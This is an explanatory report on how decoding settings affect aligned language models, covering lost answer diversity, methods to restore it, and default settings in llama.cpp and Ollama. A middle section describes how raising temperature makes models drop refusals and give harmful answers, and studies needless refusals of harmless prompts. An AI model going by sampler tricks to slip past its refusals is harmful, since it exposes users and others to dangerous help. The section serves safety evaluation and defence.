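Think's fine-tuning examples came from only two other models, which probably explains the steep early drop. Instruct started from Think's fine-tuned version and was then trained on answers from a wider range of sources. This restored a median of 40% of the diversity Think had lost, so further training can reverse at least some of the loss.

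Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the collapse "cannot be addressed at inference time alone", but they didn't test other samplers on the aligned models. Their only change at inference was to stop Think from writing out its reasoning. Its semantic diversity stayed about as low as before, and its accuracy fell by 18 percentage points on GSM8K and 32 on HumanEval. This rules out the reasoning format as the main cause of the collapse, but it doesn't show how much variety a different sampler could have restored.

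One of the study's measures, which scores how often answers to the same prompt contradict each other, also fell much less than the others. On story prompts it went from 1.16 in the base model to 1.12 in Think and 1.02 in Instruct. But a high score is weak evidence of different ideas, because two stories with the same plot can contradict each other if the hero is a baker in one and a sailor in the other.

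#### Variety that nobody wants back

Some of the lost variety was in wrong answers. The base model solved only 1.6% of the HumanEval programming problems on the first attempt, so most of its varied programs were wrong. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only the correct answers, the drop in semantic diversity shrank to less than 10% of its original size on HumanEval, about 60% in mathematics, and 83% on IFEval, a benchmark of checkable instructions.

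A judge model preferred stories from the Think and Instruct models to the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons. The RL-Zero models kept nearly all of the base model's variety in stories, but the judge preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time. A sampler that recreated the base model's distribution would also bring back its weak writing, so a useful remedy has to restore variety among the good answers.

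#### Whether the other ideas are still there

A sampler can recover missing ideas only if the model still gives them a usable probability. In a related study of opinions, *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) fine-tuned three models to favour one side of everyday decisions about values, such as individualism versus collectivism, and then told them to answer from the other side.

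The models soon chose the trained side by default almost every time. With more training, they got worse at taking the other side on request. In most of these failures, the model could no longer tell which of two answers matched the requested view. Cases where it recognised the right answer but gave the other one were rare.

A sampler wouldn't fix this, because evening out the probabilities of the two answers would make the model give each about half the time, whichever side the user had asked for. But the models had not completely lost the ability. Training them only to recognise which answer fitted which view restored much of it and left their default opinions mostly unchanged.

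Dierking and colleagues deliberately made the training one-sided, and they say the experiment isn't meant to describe deployed models, which developers train on many goals at once. Some of their models could still write arguments for the other side after they had stopped choosing it in multiple-choice questions, so the loss may look worse in a test with fixed options than in ordinary use.

#### The calibration argument

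Even when good alternatives have some probability, a sampler may be unable to separate them from bad ones. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) develops this into a general argument and tests it on 14 models.

They start with two quantities. Validity is the total probability that the model gives to acceptable answers. Diversity is the effective number of acceptable answers it uses, as a share of all those that exist:

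diversity = e^H / |V|

V is the set of acceptable answers, and H is the entropy of the model's probabilities within that set, in nats. If a user asks for a random digit, a model that gives each of the ten digits with equal probability has a diversity of 1, while a model that always answers 7 has perfect validity but a diversity of 0.1.

A model could score well on both if its token probabilities met two conditions:

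1. Every valid next token ranks above every invalid one. Banayeeanzade and colleagues call this order calibration.
2. Each valid token's probability is in proportion to the number of acceptable answers that continue from it. They call this shape calibration.

One experiment tested the ranking by having Qwen3.5-35B write very short stories beginning with "In". It forced each candidate in turn as the next token, let the model finish the story by greedy decoding, and used a judge model to score the results. The 208th most likely token led to "Ineeded to write a story, so I did", which scored 7 out of 10. The 35,007th led to a story set in Darth Vader's castle, which scored 10. Keeping only the top 100 tokens would exclude the one that led to the castle story, while keeping 40,000 would also include many that lead to broken openings.

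These losses multiply as the text gets longer. Suppose that at each of 20 steps, a cut-off keeps 80% of the valid continuations, and 95% of the tokens it keeps are valid. Then only about 1% of the acceptable texts can still appear. If the sampler picks evenly among the tokens it keeps, only 36% of the texts it produces are acceptable. A stricter cut-off would raise that share but would also exclude more of the acceptable texts.

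Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove a general version of this. If many steps force such a choice, any rule that keeps only the highest-ranked tokens must either produce many invalid texts or lose almost all the valid ones. The share of valid texts it can still produce shrinks exponentially with the number of such steps.

#### When the ranking is right

The shape of the distribution is a problem even if all the valid tokens rank above the invalid ones. Probabilities usually fall steeply over the first few tokens and then level off into a long tail. Suppose only the top two tokens are valid and each token is a tenth as likely as the one above it. The two valid tokens then have 99% of the probability, but the first is ten times as likely as the second.

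Over ten such steps, there are 1,024 acceptable texts. The model's output is only as varied as 21 equally likely texts, and about 10% of its texts already contain an invalid token. A higher temperature would bring the probabilities of the two valid tokens closer together, but it would also make invalid tokens more likely.

Truncation can help here because it can remove invalid tokens before a high temperature makes them likely. When Banayeeanzade and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for a random US state, the model ranked the valid tokens above the invalid ones. They tested an ideal cut-off, set using the number of valid tokens at each step but not their identities. This cut-off achieved perfect validity and diversity when they also adjusted the temperature.

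A sampler could therefore still produce every answer to this question from an aligned model. Top-k, top-p and min-p did worse than the ideal cut-off because they could only estimate where the valid tokens ended. When the task was to produce random digits that met a condition on their sum, even the ideal cut-off could not separate valid digits from invalid ones, because they were mixed together in the ranking.

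The researchers also compared samplers on open-ended prompts. The table gives each sampler's highest diversity among the tested settings that kept validity at 0.8 or higher. The filter in the first row kept only tokens that the judge model had approved, and it acted only on the first two tokens of each answer.

| Method | Semantic diversity | Self-BLEU (lower is more varied) |
|---|---|---|
| Filter using the judge's labels | 0.40 | 0.69 |
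| Top-k | 0.33 | 0.71 |
| Min-p | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| Top-p | 0.25 | 0.86 |
| No truncation | 0.25 | 0.86 |

The filter did best after changing only two tokens, so a small change was enough to start the model on more varied answers. But top-k also raised semantic diversity by about a third, which suggests that ordinary samplers can elicit some different ideas. The ranking of the methods is uncertain because each average has a reported spread of 0.11 to 0.15.

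#### How far the argument goes

The ranking test relied on labels from a judge model, which disagreed with human raters about a fifth of the time on whether an answer was acceptable. Its mistakes can make valid and invalid tokens look more mixed than they are. The experiments followed the ranking through only three consecutive tokens, so the exponential loss over long texts was derived in the proof but not measured.

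Perfect diversity is also a debatable standard for stories. Banayeeanzade and colleagues assume that all acceptable answers are equally desirable. That is right for random digits, but few readers would want a story about Darth Vader as often as any other kind of story.

The proof doesn't cover XTC, because XTC removes top tokens instead of keeping them. But XTC also relies on probabilities alone, so a ranking that mixes valid and invalid tokens is a problem for it too.

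The argument also doesn't show that alignment caused the problem. Banayeeanzade and colleagues leave open how much of it comes from pretraining and how much from each stage of post-training. If base models rank tokens just as badly, the ranking was already poor before alignment, and a sampler that can't fix it isn't failing to undo alignment.

#### Putting back layers of the base model

Zhang, Wang and Soh (2026) changed the aligned model itself. In *Not All Layers Need Tuning*, they replaced some of its layers (the stages of calculation that a model goes through for each token) with the corresponding layers of the base model. This needs no further training, and the resulting model takes the same amount of computation to run as the original.

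To choose which layers to replace, they asked for random digits and letters within given limits, such as a number from 0 to 5. They tried every run of consecutive layers and chose the run that gave the most varied answers while keeping at least 90% of the aligned model's validity. They replaced 6 layers in Llama-3.1-8B, 16 in Qwen2.5-7B and 11 in Gemma 2 9B, all from the middle or later part of the model.

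The researchers compared the restored and aligned models using the same sampler, min-p at 0.1 with a temperature of 1. In poems, stories and jokes, semantic diversity rose by an average of 42.5%, and a judge model's quality scores fell by 2.1%. On questions with many correct answers, such as naming a national park, the share of correct answers that appeared at least once rose by 169.5%, and precision fell by 1.8%.

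The choice of layers mattered. Replacing the same number of layers at the start of the model changed little, and replacing them at the end sometimes made the answers much worse. Averaging the weights of the whole base and aligned models raised diversity in creative writing by 27.3% but lowered quality by 6.0%.

Zhang and colleagues write that decoding methods cannot recover diversity lost in post-training. Their experiments support the weaker claim that min-p at 0.1 leaves a lot of variety unused. The restored models were still ahead at temperature 1.5, so a higher temperature didn't make the method redundant. But they didn't search for the sampler settings that would bring the aligned model closest to the restored one, and they say that a wider range of temperatures and samplers still needs testing.

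#### Asking for several answers, or training for them

A different prompt can also make answers more varied. *Verbalized Sampling* (2025) proposes asking the model for several answers in one reply, with a probability for each. In creative writing, this method produced answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as those from asking directly for one answer.

This method changes neither the weights nor the sampler, so the additional ideas must still have been available in the aligned model. It may work because each answer can depend on the earlier ones. The longer replies make each request cost more, but a user can try the method with any chat model, including one whose sampler settings are fixed.

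In *PRISM*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) train a model to give varied answers. They collect answers to each prompt from several other models and select a small set that covers as many approaches as possible. During training, they also add random noise to the model's internal representation of a few special tokens in the prompt. The model learns to associate different noise with different good answers, so new noise at generation time leads to a new answer.

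The table compares PRISM with verbalized sampling and with FIRE, a sampler that draws the first token at a very high temperature and the rest normally. Two aligned models wrote 30 stories for each of 100 prompts. The diversity score measures how much the stories differ in meaning, and the quality score comes from judge models. Both scores run from 0 to 100.

| Method | Diversity, Qwen2.5-7B | Quality, Qwen2.5-7B | Diversity, Llama-3.1-8B | Quality, Llama-3.1-8B |
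|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 30.2 | 36.1 | 29.9 | 36.0 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 30.9 | 43.7 | 29.6 | 41.7 |
| Verbalized sampling | 42.1 | 42.3 | 40.7 | 40.4 |
| FIRE | 40.9 | 44.0 | 39.1 | 41.8 |
| PRISM | 41.4 | 51.0 | 39.6 | 48.8 |

PRISM has the best quality, but its diversity score is only half a point higher than FIRE's. In Xu and colleagues' results, FIRE, which treats only the first token differently, raised semantic diversity by about a third, and by more than half in a second test where the models continued passages from books. This is the strongest evidence here that a sampler can give an aligned model more varied ideas, although Xu and colleagues say that inference-time methods can stop at surface-level changes. It also fits the finding that a filter on two tokens was enough to change whole answers.

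FIRE's higher quality score is harder to explain. There is no obvious reason why a random first word would make a story better, so this result needs to be replicated.

Randomness can also lower quality if the model hasn't been trained to use it. Adding PRISM's noise at generation time to an ordinary fine-tuned model increased diversity but reduced quality by about 3 to 6 points. PRISM's training avoided that loss, but it requires access to the weights and a large set of varied examples.

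Samplers therefore seem to bring back some of the variety of ideas, but probably not all. In the Olmo models, semantic diversity in stories was 0.54 for the base model and 0.20 for Think. A gain of a third, like those from top-k and FIRE, would raise Think's score to only about 0.27. This comparison is rough because the studies used different models and embeddings. A better test would run the same samplers on an aligned model and its own base model, and count only the good answers.

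### Tasks the aligned model could not solve

A sampler could also recover an ability, such as solving a problem that the aligned model always gets wrong. This counts as recovery only if the base model could solve the problem. Post-training mostly improved the Olmo models at mathematics and programming, so there was little for a sampler to recover in those areas.

On GSM8K, the base model solved 56% of the problems on its first attempt and Think solved 93%. With 16 attempts per problem, the base model solved 95%, about as many as the assistants did. Post-training made the model more reliable at problems it could already solve sometimes. On HumanEval, however, the base model solved only 14% of the problems within 16 attempts, compared with 96% for Think and 98% for Instruct.

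TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, is an exception. At least one of the base model's 16 answers was correct for 28.5% of the questions, compared with 19.3% for Think and 19.6% for Instruct. Alignment training may have made some correct answers too unlikely to appear. But varied guesses are more likely to include a correct one by luck, and a user wouldn't know which of the 16 to believe. The most common answer was correct for less than 10% of the questions with each of the three models.

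Zhang and colleagues tested their restored models on GSM8K problems that the aligned model had failed under greedy decoding. The restored models solved more of these problems than the aligned models did, whether they had one attempt or 64. However, the choice of problems favoured the restored models. A model that was only as good as the aligned one, but made different mistakes, would also do better on problems chosen because the aligned one had failed them. A test on all the problems would show whether restoring layers improves performance at mathematics overall.

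#### Sharpening instead of flattening

The best case for hidden ability comes from a method that does nearly the opposite of XTC. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, propose power sampling, which makes the texts a model already considers likely even more likely. It aims to draw each complete text with a probability proportional to

p(text)^α

where α is greater than 1. This differs from lowering the temperature, which sharpens one token at a time. Suppose again that a story starts with A 60% of the time, followed by one of two equally likely endings, or with B 40% of the time, followed by a single ending. The table shows the probability of each complete story.

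| Method | A, first ending | A, second ending | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered probabilities | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 35% | 35% | 31% |
| Power sampling, α = 2 | 26% | 26% | 47% |

In a mathematics problem, a model might choose between a common first step, A, that leads to many uncertain solutions and a less common one, B, that leads reliably to one solution. A low temperature favours A. Power sampling favours B because B leads to the most likely complete text.

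A model can't calculate the probability of every possible text, so power sampling writes a passage, picks a random point in it, and rewrites everything after that point. It then tends to keep whichever version has the higher overall probability under the model. It repeats this many times, so it needs much more computing time than ordinary sampling.

Karan and Du report that, on mathematics, programming and science questions, base models using this method nearly matched models trained with reinforcement learning, and sometimes beat them. The method didn't change the weights, so the base models must already have been able to produce those solutions, and "hidden capability" is a fair description of this.

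But power sampling found this ability in a model that had not yet gone through alignment training, so it didn't recover anything that training had removed. It also found the better answers by concentrating probability on likely texts. XTC and high temperatures move probability away from the model's first choices, which usually lowered accuracy in the tests on mathematics and code. For reasoning tasks, there is little evidence that either recovers an ability that post-training removed.

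## Refusals and safety when the sampler changes

Post-training makes a model likely to refuse harmful requests, often starting with words such as "I'm sorry". A sampler that changes the probability of that opening can change how often the model refuses. Earlier research found that changes in decoding alone can make some aligned models give harmful answers.

### Why sampling can add or remove refusals

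Suppose a model can begin its answer in only two ways, one that leads to a refusal and one that leads to compliance. The table shows the chance of a refusal for three invented requests.

| Request | Temperature 1 | Greedy | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly harmful | 97% | 100% | 99.9% | 85% |
| Borderline | 60% | 100% | 69% | 55% |
| Probably harmless | 30% | 0% | 16% | 40% |

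With greedy decoding, the model always does whichever is more likely, refusing or complying. A high temperature moves the probability of refusal toward 50% for every request. At temperature 2, the model refuses the harmful request less often and the harmless one more often.

Truncation can have the opposite effect. With top-p at 0.95 and temperature 1, the model would always refuse the clearly harmful request, because the refusing opening alone has at least 95% of the probability. The chances of refusing the other two requests would stay at 60% and 30%.

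A model leans toward refusing or answering before it writes the first word, even though an answer can open in many ways. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) used the model's internal state at the end of the prompt to predict whether its greedy answer would be a refusal. The predictions scored at least 0.99 for all seven models tested, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The sampler can still pick words that go against this leaning.

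### How many refusals disappear

Howard and colleagues gave each model 1,300 prompts it should refuse and 1,350 it should answer. The models had up to 27 billion parameters and ran with any reasoning mode switched off. The researchers recorded which prompts each model refused under greedy decoding, then sampled ten answers to every prompt at three temperatures. Three judge models voted on whether each answer was a refusal.

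The table shows the share of prompts refused under greedy decoding that still got a coherent refusal under sampling. The average and range cover seven models and three sets of prompts. The last column gives the share of refused prompts that got a coherent non-refusal in at least one of the ten answers, from the best model to the worst.

| Temperature | Refusals kept, average | Refusals kept, range | At least one non-refusal in ten |
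|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 96.8% | 94.0% to 99.7% | 3% to 17% |
| 1.5 | 95.1% | 90.6% to 98.6% | 6% to 26% |
| 2.0 | 91.9% | 84.0% to 97.9% | 15% to 38% |

Even at temperature 1, an ordinary setting, about 3% of the refusals disappeared.

Failures to refuse cluster on certain prompts. At temperature 2, about 6% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers to harmful prompts it had refused were coherent non-refusals. If every prompt carried the same risk, about 47% of the prompts would get at least one coherent non-refusal in ten attempts. The observed figure was 25%, although it also covers some harmless prompts that the model had refused. Most of the risk probably comes from requests the model was already close to answering.

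Losing a refusal does not always mean that the model gives a harmful answer. Some of the lost refusals were unnecessary, and others were replaced by gibberish, which Howard and colleagues did not count as a refusal. Gibberish made up as much as 7% of Qwen3.8-27B's answers on one set of prompts, so it explains part of that model's drop to 84%.

The study doesn't give the share of lost refusals that became harmful answers. For 31 prompts the researchers examined more closely, the judges labelled 104 of 310 sampled answers as coherent non-refusals and 31 as harmful. On prompts the models had answered harmlessly under greedy decoding, only 0.7% to 1.4% of the answers at temperature 2 were harmful.

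The table can't show which model is most robust, because the models used different truncation settings. Six used their developers' recommended settings. Llama-3.1-8B normally uses top-p at 0.9, but almost all its answers were gibberish in a trial at temperature 2, so the researchers switched it to p-less sampling. Three of the researchers had helped develop p-less sampling or min-p, both of which make high temperatures more usable, so they have an interest in showing that high temperatures can be safe.

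#### New wording or a new decision

Sampling changes how a model refuses much more than whether it refuses. On the harmful prompts in JailbreakBench, a standard set of harmful and harmless requests, Qwen2.5-7B refused 91 times under greedy decoding and began 87 of those refusals with "I'm sorry, but I". At higher temperatures, it more often explained why the request was wrong or offered an alternative.

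On the harmful prompts that Qwen2.5-7B had refused, the share of sampled answers that opened with a standard refusal phrase fell from 72.5% at temperature 1 to 47.3% at temperature 2. The share that the judges counted as refusals fell only from 95.6% to 92.5%. Counting refusals by searching for stock phrases would therefore show a drop of 25 points instead of 3.

*SafeChain* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared such phrase matching with human labels on 272 answers from reasoning models. Phrase matching agreed with the human labels on whether an answer was safe in 70.2% of cases, while Llama-Guard, a model trained to detect unsafe text, agreed in 88.2%.

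### Keeping refusals while sampling everything else

A simple way to preserve refusals is to generate a complete greedy answer first, return it if it is a refusal, and otherwise sample a new answer. This nearly doubles the waiting time. Refusal-gated decoding stops the greedy attempt as soon as it can't be a recognised refusal:

1. The model starts a greedy answer, and the software compares the text with a list of known refusal openings after each token.
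2. If the text can no longer match any opening on the list, the software discards it and samples a new answer from the original prompt.
3. If the text still matches, the model finishes the greedy answer, and the user receives that refusal.

The software checks whether a greedy answer begins with a phrase on a list of refusals. The list combines standard phrases with 2 to 20 openings learned for each model. An answer that starts with "I" could still become "I cannot", so the check continues. If the next word is "think", the software discards both words and starts sampling.

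Sampling starts again from the original prompt, so the discarded words do not affect the new answer, and its probabilities are exactly those of ordinary sampling. When the greedy answer was not a refusal, the check used one to three extra tokens on average and added 2% to 4% to the typical waiting time.

At temperature 2, the method raised the average share of refusals kept from 91.9% to 98.3%. The share of refused prompts with at least one non-refusal in ten attempts fell from 15–38% to 2–12%. The method still used ordinary sampling for at least 98.1% of the requests that a model answered under greedy decoding.

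Howard and colleagues also tested classifiers that screen prompts for harmful content and use greedy decoding for suspicious ones. Two of them kept about as many refusals. But on JailbreakBench, one triggered greedy decoding for up to 77% of the prompts that the model would have answered, so those answers lost their variety. A classifier flags requests that look harmful, which may not be the same ones the model would refuse.

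The remaining failures come mostly from refusals with unusual openings. About 20% of Qwen2.5-7B's greedy refusals did not match the list, and about a fifth of those became non-refusals when sampled. Many of the missed refusals changed the subject or criticised the request without declining it outright. A second version of the method also uses the prediction from the model's internal state. This version catches some of these refusals and skips the greedy check when the model is clearly going to answer.

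#### The cost in needless refusals

If a model refuses a harmless request under greedy decoding, refusal-gated decoding preserves that refusal too. The table shows results at temperature 2 on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts from WildJailbreak, another safety benchmark. Gibberish counts as a failure in every column.

| Model | Harmful refused, greedy | Harmful refused, sampled | Harmful refused, gated | Harmless answered, greedy | Harmless answered, sampled | Harmless answered, gated |
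|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75.6% | 73.2% | 75.6% | 94.0% | 94.8% | 93.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.5% | 83.9% | 86.7% | 90.8% | 91.8% | 90.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.3% | 78.7% | 89.2% | 91.9% | 84.7% | 84.0% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 82.2% | 80.4% | 83.1% | 85.3% | 85.6% | 84.4% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 85.0% | 78.6% | 86.2% | 88.3% | 89.7% | 87.2% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 76.9% | 75.7% | 78.1% | 93.8% | 94.4% | 93.5% |
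| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.7% | 71.9% | 75.7% | 94.2% | 93.0% | 91.9% |

Ordinary sampling reduced refusals of harmful requests in all seven models, but five of them also answered more harmless requests. On XSTest, a benchmark that includes harmless questions with alarming wording, however, Gemma-4-E2B refused more of the harmful prompts when sampled (85.1%) than under greedy decoding (83.5%).

With the gate, the model can refuse a harmless request at two points, first in the greedy attempt and then in the sampled answer, so it can answer fewer harmless requests than with greedy decoding or sampling alone. On XSTest, Llama-3.1-8B answered 92.0% of the harmless prompts with greedy decoding, 88.5% with sampling and 86.5% with the gate. Across all models and prompt sets, the gate answered between 0.2 and 8.1 percentage points fewer harmless prompts than ordinary sampling.

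Whether that is a good trade depends on how many requests are harmful. For Llama-3.1-8B on WildJailbreak, the gate refused 3.7 percentage points more of the harmful prompts and answered 1.0 point fewer of the harmless ones. If one request in a hundred is harmful, then out of 100,000 requests the gate would refuse 37 more harmful ones and about 1,000 more harmless ones. Needless refusals would probably be rarer in practice, since the harmless test prompts were chosen partly to provoke them. A developer would still have to decide whether an extra harmful answer is worse than several needless refusals.

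The gate also can't improve much on the model's own decisions. Llama-3.1-8B fails to refuse about a quarter of the harmful WildJailbreak prompts under greedy decoding, and the gate sends those to ordinary sampling. All the WildJailbreak prompts in this test were plain requests, so the results don't show how well the gate works when a user disguises a harmful request.

### Why studies disagree about top-p and top-k

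Howard and colleagues kept each model's truncation settings fixed. Two other groups varied them along with temperature, using reasoning models.

Jiang and colleagues tested two models from the DeepSeek-R1 family, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Safety declined as temperature rose, but changing top-p or top-k had no significant effect. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making Before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the same two models after training them to decide, before reasoning, whether to refuse. Temperature again had the strongest effect, but higher top-p and top-k also made harmful answers somewhat more common.

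| | Howard and colleagues | Jiang and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Seven chat models | Two reasoning models | The same two after safety training |
| Measure | Greedy refusals kept | Safe answers | Successful attacks |
| Higher temperature | Fewer refusals kept | Less safe | Less safe, especially above 0.8 |
| Looser top-p or top-k | Not tested | No significant effect | Slightly less safe |

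Safety training could explain why the results on truncation differ. The 7-billion-parameter model without safety training gave safe answers only about a third of the time on one benchmark, so its unsafe continuations must often have been among the most likely. Cutting off unlikely tokens removes few of those. After safety training, most unsafe continuations should be unlikely, so a looser cut-off would let more of them through. Neither group tested this explanation.

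The measured effect of top-p also depends on the temperature at which researchers vary it. In the invented example above, the clearly harmful request has a 97% chance of a refusal at temperature 1 and a 99.7% chance at 0.6, the default for these models. Changing top-p at 0.6 could affect that chance by at most 0.3 points, while raising the temperature to 1.2 would lower it to 94.8%.

Jiang and colleagues may also have missed a small effect. Their other tests with random sampling used sets of only 50 or 60 prompts. If they used the same sets here, a difference of two percentage points would come from a single prompt.

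#### Differences in prompts

Studies that use the same benchmark don't always use the same prompts. Howard and colleagues used plain requests from WildJailbreak, while Jiang and colleagues and Chen and colleagues used prompts from it that disguise the harmful request.

How much a sampler changes a model's refusal rate depends on the prompts. In the two-way example, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 lowers a 99.99% chance of refusing a blatant request to 99%, and an 80% chance of refusing a borderline request to 67%. A benchmark full of blatant requests will therefore make a model look less sensitive to its sampler than one with many borderline requests.

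Some benchmarks deliberately include harder requests. For *S-Eval*, an automatic safety test with 220,000 prompts, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model to rewrite requests that other models easily refuse, making the harmful purpose less obvious. Results from such prompts should depend more on the sampler, and they may change as models learn to recognise the rewritten requests.

#### Differences in scoring

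For the effect of temperature, Jiang and colleagues quote only the share of prompts for which all five sampled answers were safe. For the 7-billion-parameter model, this share fell from 30% to less than 20% as the temperature rose to 1.2. It can fall even if the overall proportion of safe answers stays the same. Suppose a model always answers half the prompts safely and the other half unsafely. All five answers are then safe for 50% of the prompts. If each answer instead has an independent 50% chance of being safe, half the answers are still safe on average, but all five are safe for only about 3% of the prompts.

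In their results for the same model at its default settings, the two measures were far apart. On 60 prompts, 35.3% of all answers were safe, but all five answers were safe for only 15% of the prompts. A measure over several attempts is useful because a user can ask again, but it shouldn't be compared with an average over single answers.

Studies also differ in how they count gibberish. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024), a set of 440 unsafe instructions on 44 topics, counts an answer as compliance if it gives substantial help, even if it also contains a warning. Everything else, including gibberish, counts as a refusal, so a temperature high enough to produce gibberish could make a model seem safer. Howard and colleagues count gibberish as a lost refusal. If a model gives eight refusals, one harmful answer and one string of nonsense, its refusal rate is 90% by the first rule and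 80% by the second.

The choice of judge model can change the results as much as the sampler does. Chen and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter model on WildJailbreak before safety training. Its attack success rate was 64.4% in their main tests, judged by DeepSeek-V3.2, and 79.6% in their supplementary tests, judged by GPT-4o-mini. On another set of prompts, the 8-billion-parameter model's rate was 52.9% in the main tests and 32.3% in the supplementary ones. They used GPT-4o-mini to judge their tests of sampler settings, so the trend across settings is more reliable than the rates themselves.

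### Repetition penalties, DRY and XTC

These experiments varied temperature and, in two cases, truncation, but none varied a repetition penalty, DRY or XTC. Howard and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-7B with a repetition penalty of 1.05 and Qwen3.5-9B with a presence penalty of 1.5, but they kept both fixed, so their results can't show what the penalties did. The three groups also didn't measure how samplers affect truthfulness, tone or consistency of character. XTC's instruction-following scores don't show how it affects refusals, because following a required format is different from declining a request.

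Judging by the formulas, such tests should look for different effects from different penalties. Presence and frequency penalties that count only the model's own output don't affect the first token of a new answer, so they can't change how a refusal starts. A repetition penalty also counts the prompt, so it can affect the opening if the user's message or an earlier turn contains the same words.

DRY could affect a second refusal in a long conversation if the software also checks earlier turns for repeated text. Suppose the model has already written "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" and begins the same sentence again. After "I'm sorry, but I", about six tokens match, so DRY at its original settings subtracts 7.5 from the score of "can", the start of "can't". The model would probably write "cannot" or "won't" instead, since the sentence already reads like the start of a refusal. It would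 be useful to test whether repeated refusals only change their wording or sometimes turn into compliance.

XTC leaves near-certain tokens alone, so it should not affect an almost certain refusal. On a borderline request, it could remove the opening of a refusal, or it could remove the opening of a helpful answer and cause a needless refusal. Even when it removes a refusing opening, the remaining token might start another refusal, as "Unfortunately" does. The net effect can't be worked out from the formula alone, and temperature results are a poor guide to it because temperature never changes which opening is most likely.

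### What a safety score applies to

A safety score applies to a model with particular sampler settings. Llama-3.1-8B refused 92.0% of JailbreakBench's harmful requests under greedy decoding and 86.3% at temperature 2 with p-less sampling. With its usual top-p setting at temperature 2, almost every answer would be gibberish, and a test that counts gibberish as refusal could give the model a score near 100%.

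Evaluators should report the temperature, truncation settings and penalties used in a safety test, and the order in which the software applies them. They should count gibberish separately and include harmless requests, since a sampler can reduce harmful answers by making the model refuse more of everything. Several answers per prompt are better than one, because a single greedy answer can't show that the model fails to refuse one time in ten.

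If a service uses fixed sampler settings, its developers can test the model at those settings. Developers who release a model's weights can't control which sampler people use, so a test at the recommended settings covers only part of the model's possible behavior.

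## What deployed software and services do

The default samplers in llama.cpp and Ollama, two popular programs for running models on one's own computer, remove unlikely tokens but do nothing to prevent repetition.

### Default settings

The table gives the defaults in Debian's *llama-server*, a manual page for llama.cpp's server program, and in Ollama's *Modelfile Reference*.

| Setting | llama.cpp | Ollama |
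|---|---|---|
| Repetition penalty | 1.0 (off) | 1.0 (off) |
| Presence and frequency penalties | off | not listed |
| DRY | off | not listed |
| XTC | off | not listed |
| Temperature | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Top-k | 40 | 40 |
| Top-p | 0.95 | 0.9 |
| Min-p | 0.05 | 0 (off) |

Ollama used to penalise repetition by default but no longer does. An April 2026 copy of its *Modelfile Reference* gives a default penalty of 1.1, and Hollows lists the same value. That strength made code worse in Hollows's tests, so programmers probably benefit from the change. People whose models loop without the penalty now have to turn it on themselves.

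The other defaults make text more predictable. In the example of the woman who opens a box, llama.cpp's top-p setting removes "tooth". Together with the temperature of 0.8, this raises the probability of "letter" from 45% to 54%. An older llama.cpp manual lists stricter cut-offs of 0.9 for top-p and 0.1 for min-p.

llama.cpp applies the penalties and DRY first, then truncation, then XTC and finally temperature. XTC therefore comes after the truncation samplers, as its inventor recommends, and a higher temperature doesn't make it remove more words. But truncation acts on scores that the penalties have already lowered. Min-p at 0.05 removes every token whose logit is more than 3 below the highest one, so a penalty that would have left a correct token with a small chance can rule it out completely.

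#### How far back the penalties look

If a user turns on DRY in llama.cpp and leaves its other settings at their defaults, DRY checks only the last 64 tokens. A 70-token paragraph can repeat forever without a penalty, because the previous copy of each token is always out of range. If a loop repeats every 60 tokens, only four tokens of the earlier copy are in range, so the match is at most four tokens long and the penalty is at most 2.5. A longer range would catch these loops, but it would also penalise quotations from a document further back in the prompt.

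The repetition penalty has the same default range. Hollows found that setting its range to −1, which llama.cpp's documentation described as the whole context, turned the penalty off. A user who tested the penalty with that setting would have concluded that it had no effect. Debian's manual page no longer lists the option, but Ollama's reference still does. Hollows did not test Ollama, which may not have the same fault.

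### Settings that come with the model

Ollama's defaults don't always apply, because a downloaded model can include its own. In March 2026, Ollama's developers fixed a fault that made Qwen 3.5 models repeat themselves "due to no presence penalty", according to PenguinPulse's *Ollama v0.17.5 Adds Qwen 3.5 Models, Fixes GPU/CPU Split & MLX Crashes* (2026). Some users had to download the models again to get the fix. Ollama can therefore apply a presence penalty even though its reference doesn't list one, so it might also support DRY and XTC, which the reference doesn't list either.

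Qwen's developers appear to recommend a fairly strong presence penalty. Howard and colleagues, who used the recommended settings for most of their models, ran Qwen3.5-9B with a penalty of 1.5. At temperature 1, this cuts the odds of every token already used to 22% of their original value. To reduce repetition moderately, OpenAI suggests a penalty of no more than 1. A presence penalty of 1.5 does little against an established loop, so it probably helps by making loops less likely to start.

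Software can also fail to apply a model's own settings. Releasebot's *Ollama Release Notes* (2026) describe a fix from November 2026 for programs that connect to Ollama through its OpenAI-compatible interface. Before the fix, if such a program didn't specify a temperature or top-p, Ollama set both to 1.0 instead of using the model's own values. Ollama's native chat interface did use the model's values. The same model could therefore seem more erratic in one application than in another, even if neither user had changed a setting.

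### What the programs offer

llama.cpp has one of the widest selections. Besides the samplers in the table, it offers top-nσ, locally typical sampling and a newer method called adaptive-p, which favours tokens near a probability that the user chooses. All three are off by default.

Other programs offer fewer sampling options. nm-vllm's *Sampling Parameters*, the manual for a variant of vLLM, covers the three older penalties, top-k, top-p and min-p. The mistral.rs guide *Sampling parameters* includes min-p and DRY. Hugging Face's text-generation function has the repetition penalty but no presence or frequency penalty, according to Hollows, so its users can't simply switch to a subtractive penalty.

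SillyTavern's *Common Settings* describes both DRY and XTC. SillyTavern is an interface for chatting with models that run in another program, so a setting has an effect only if that program supports it.

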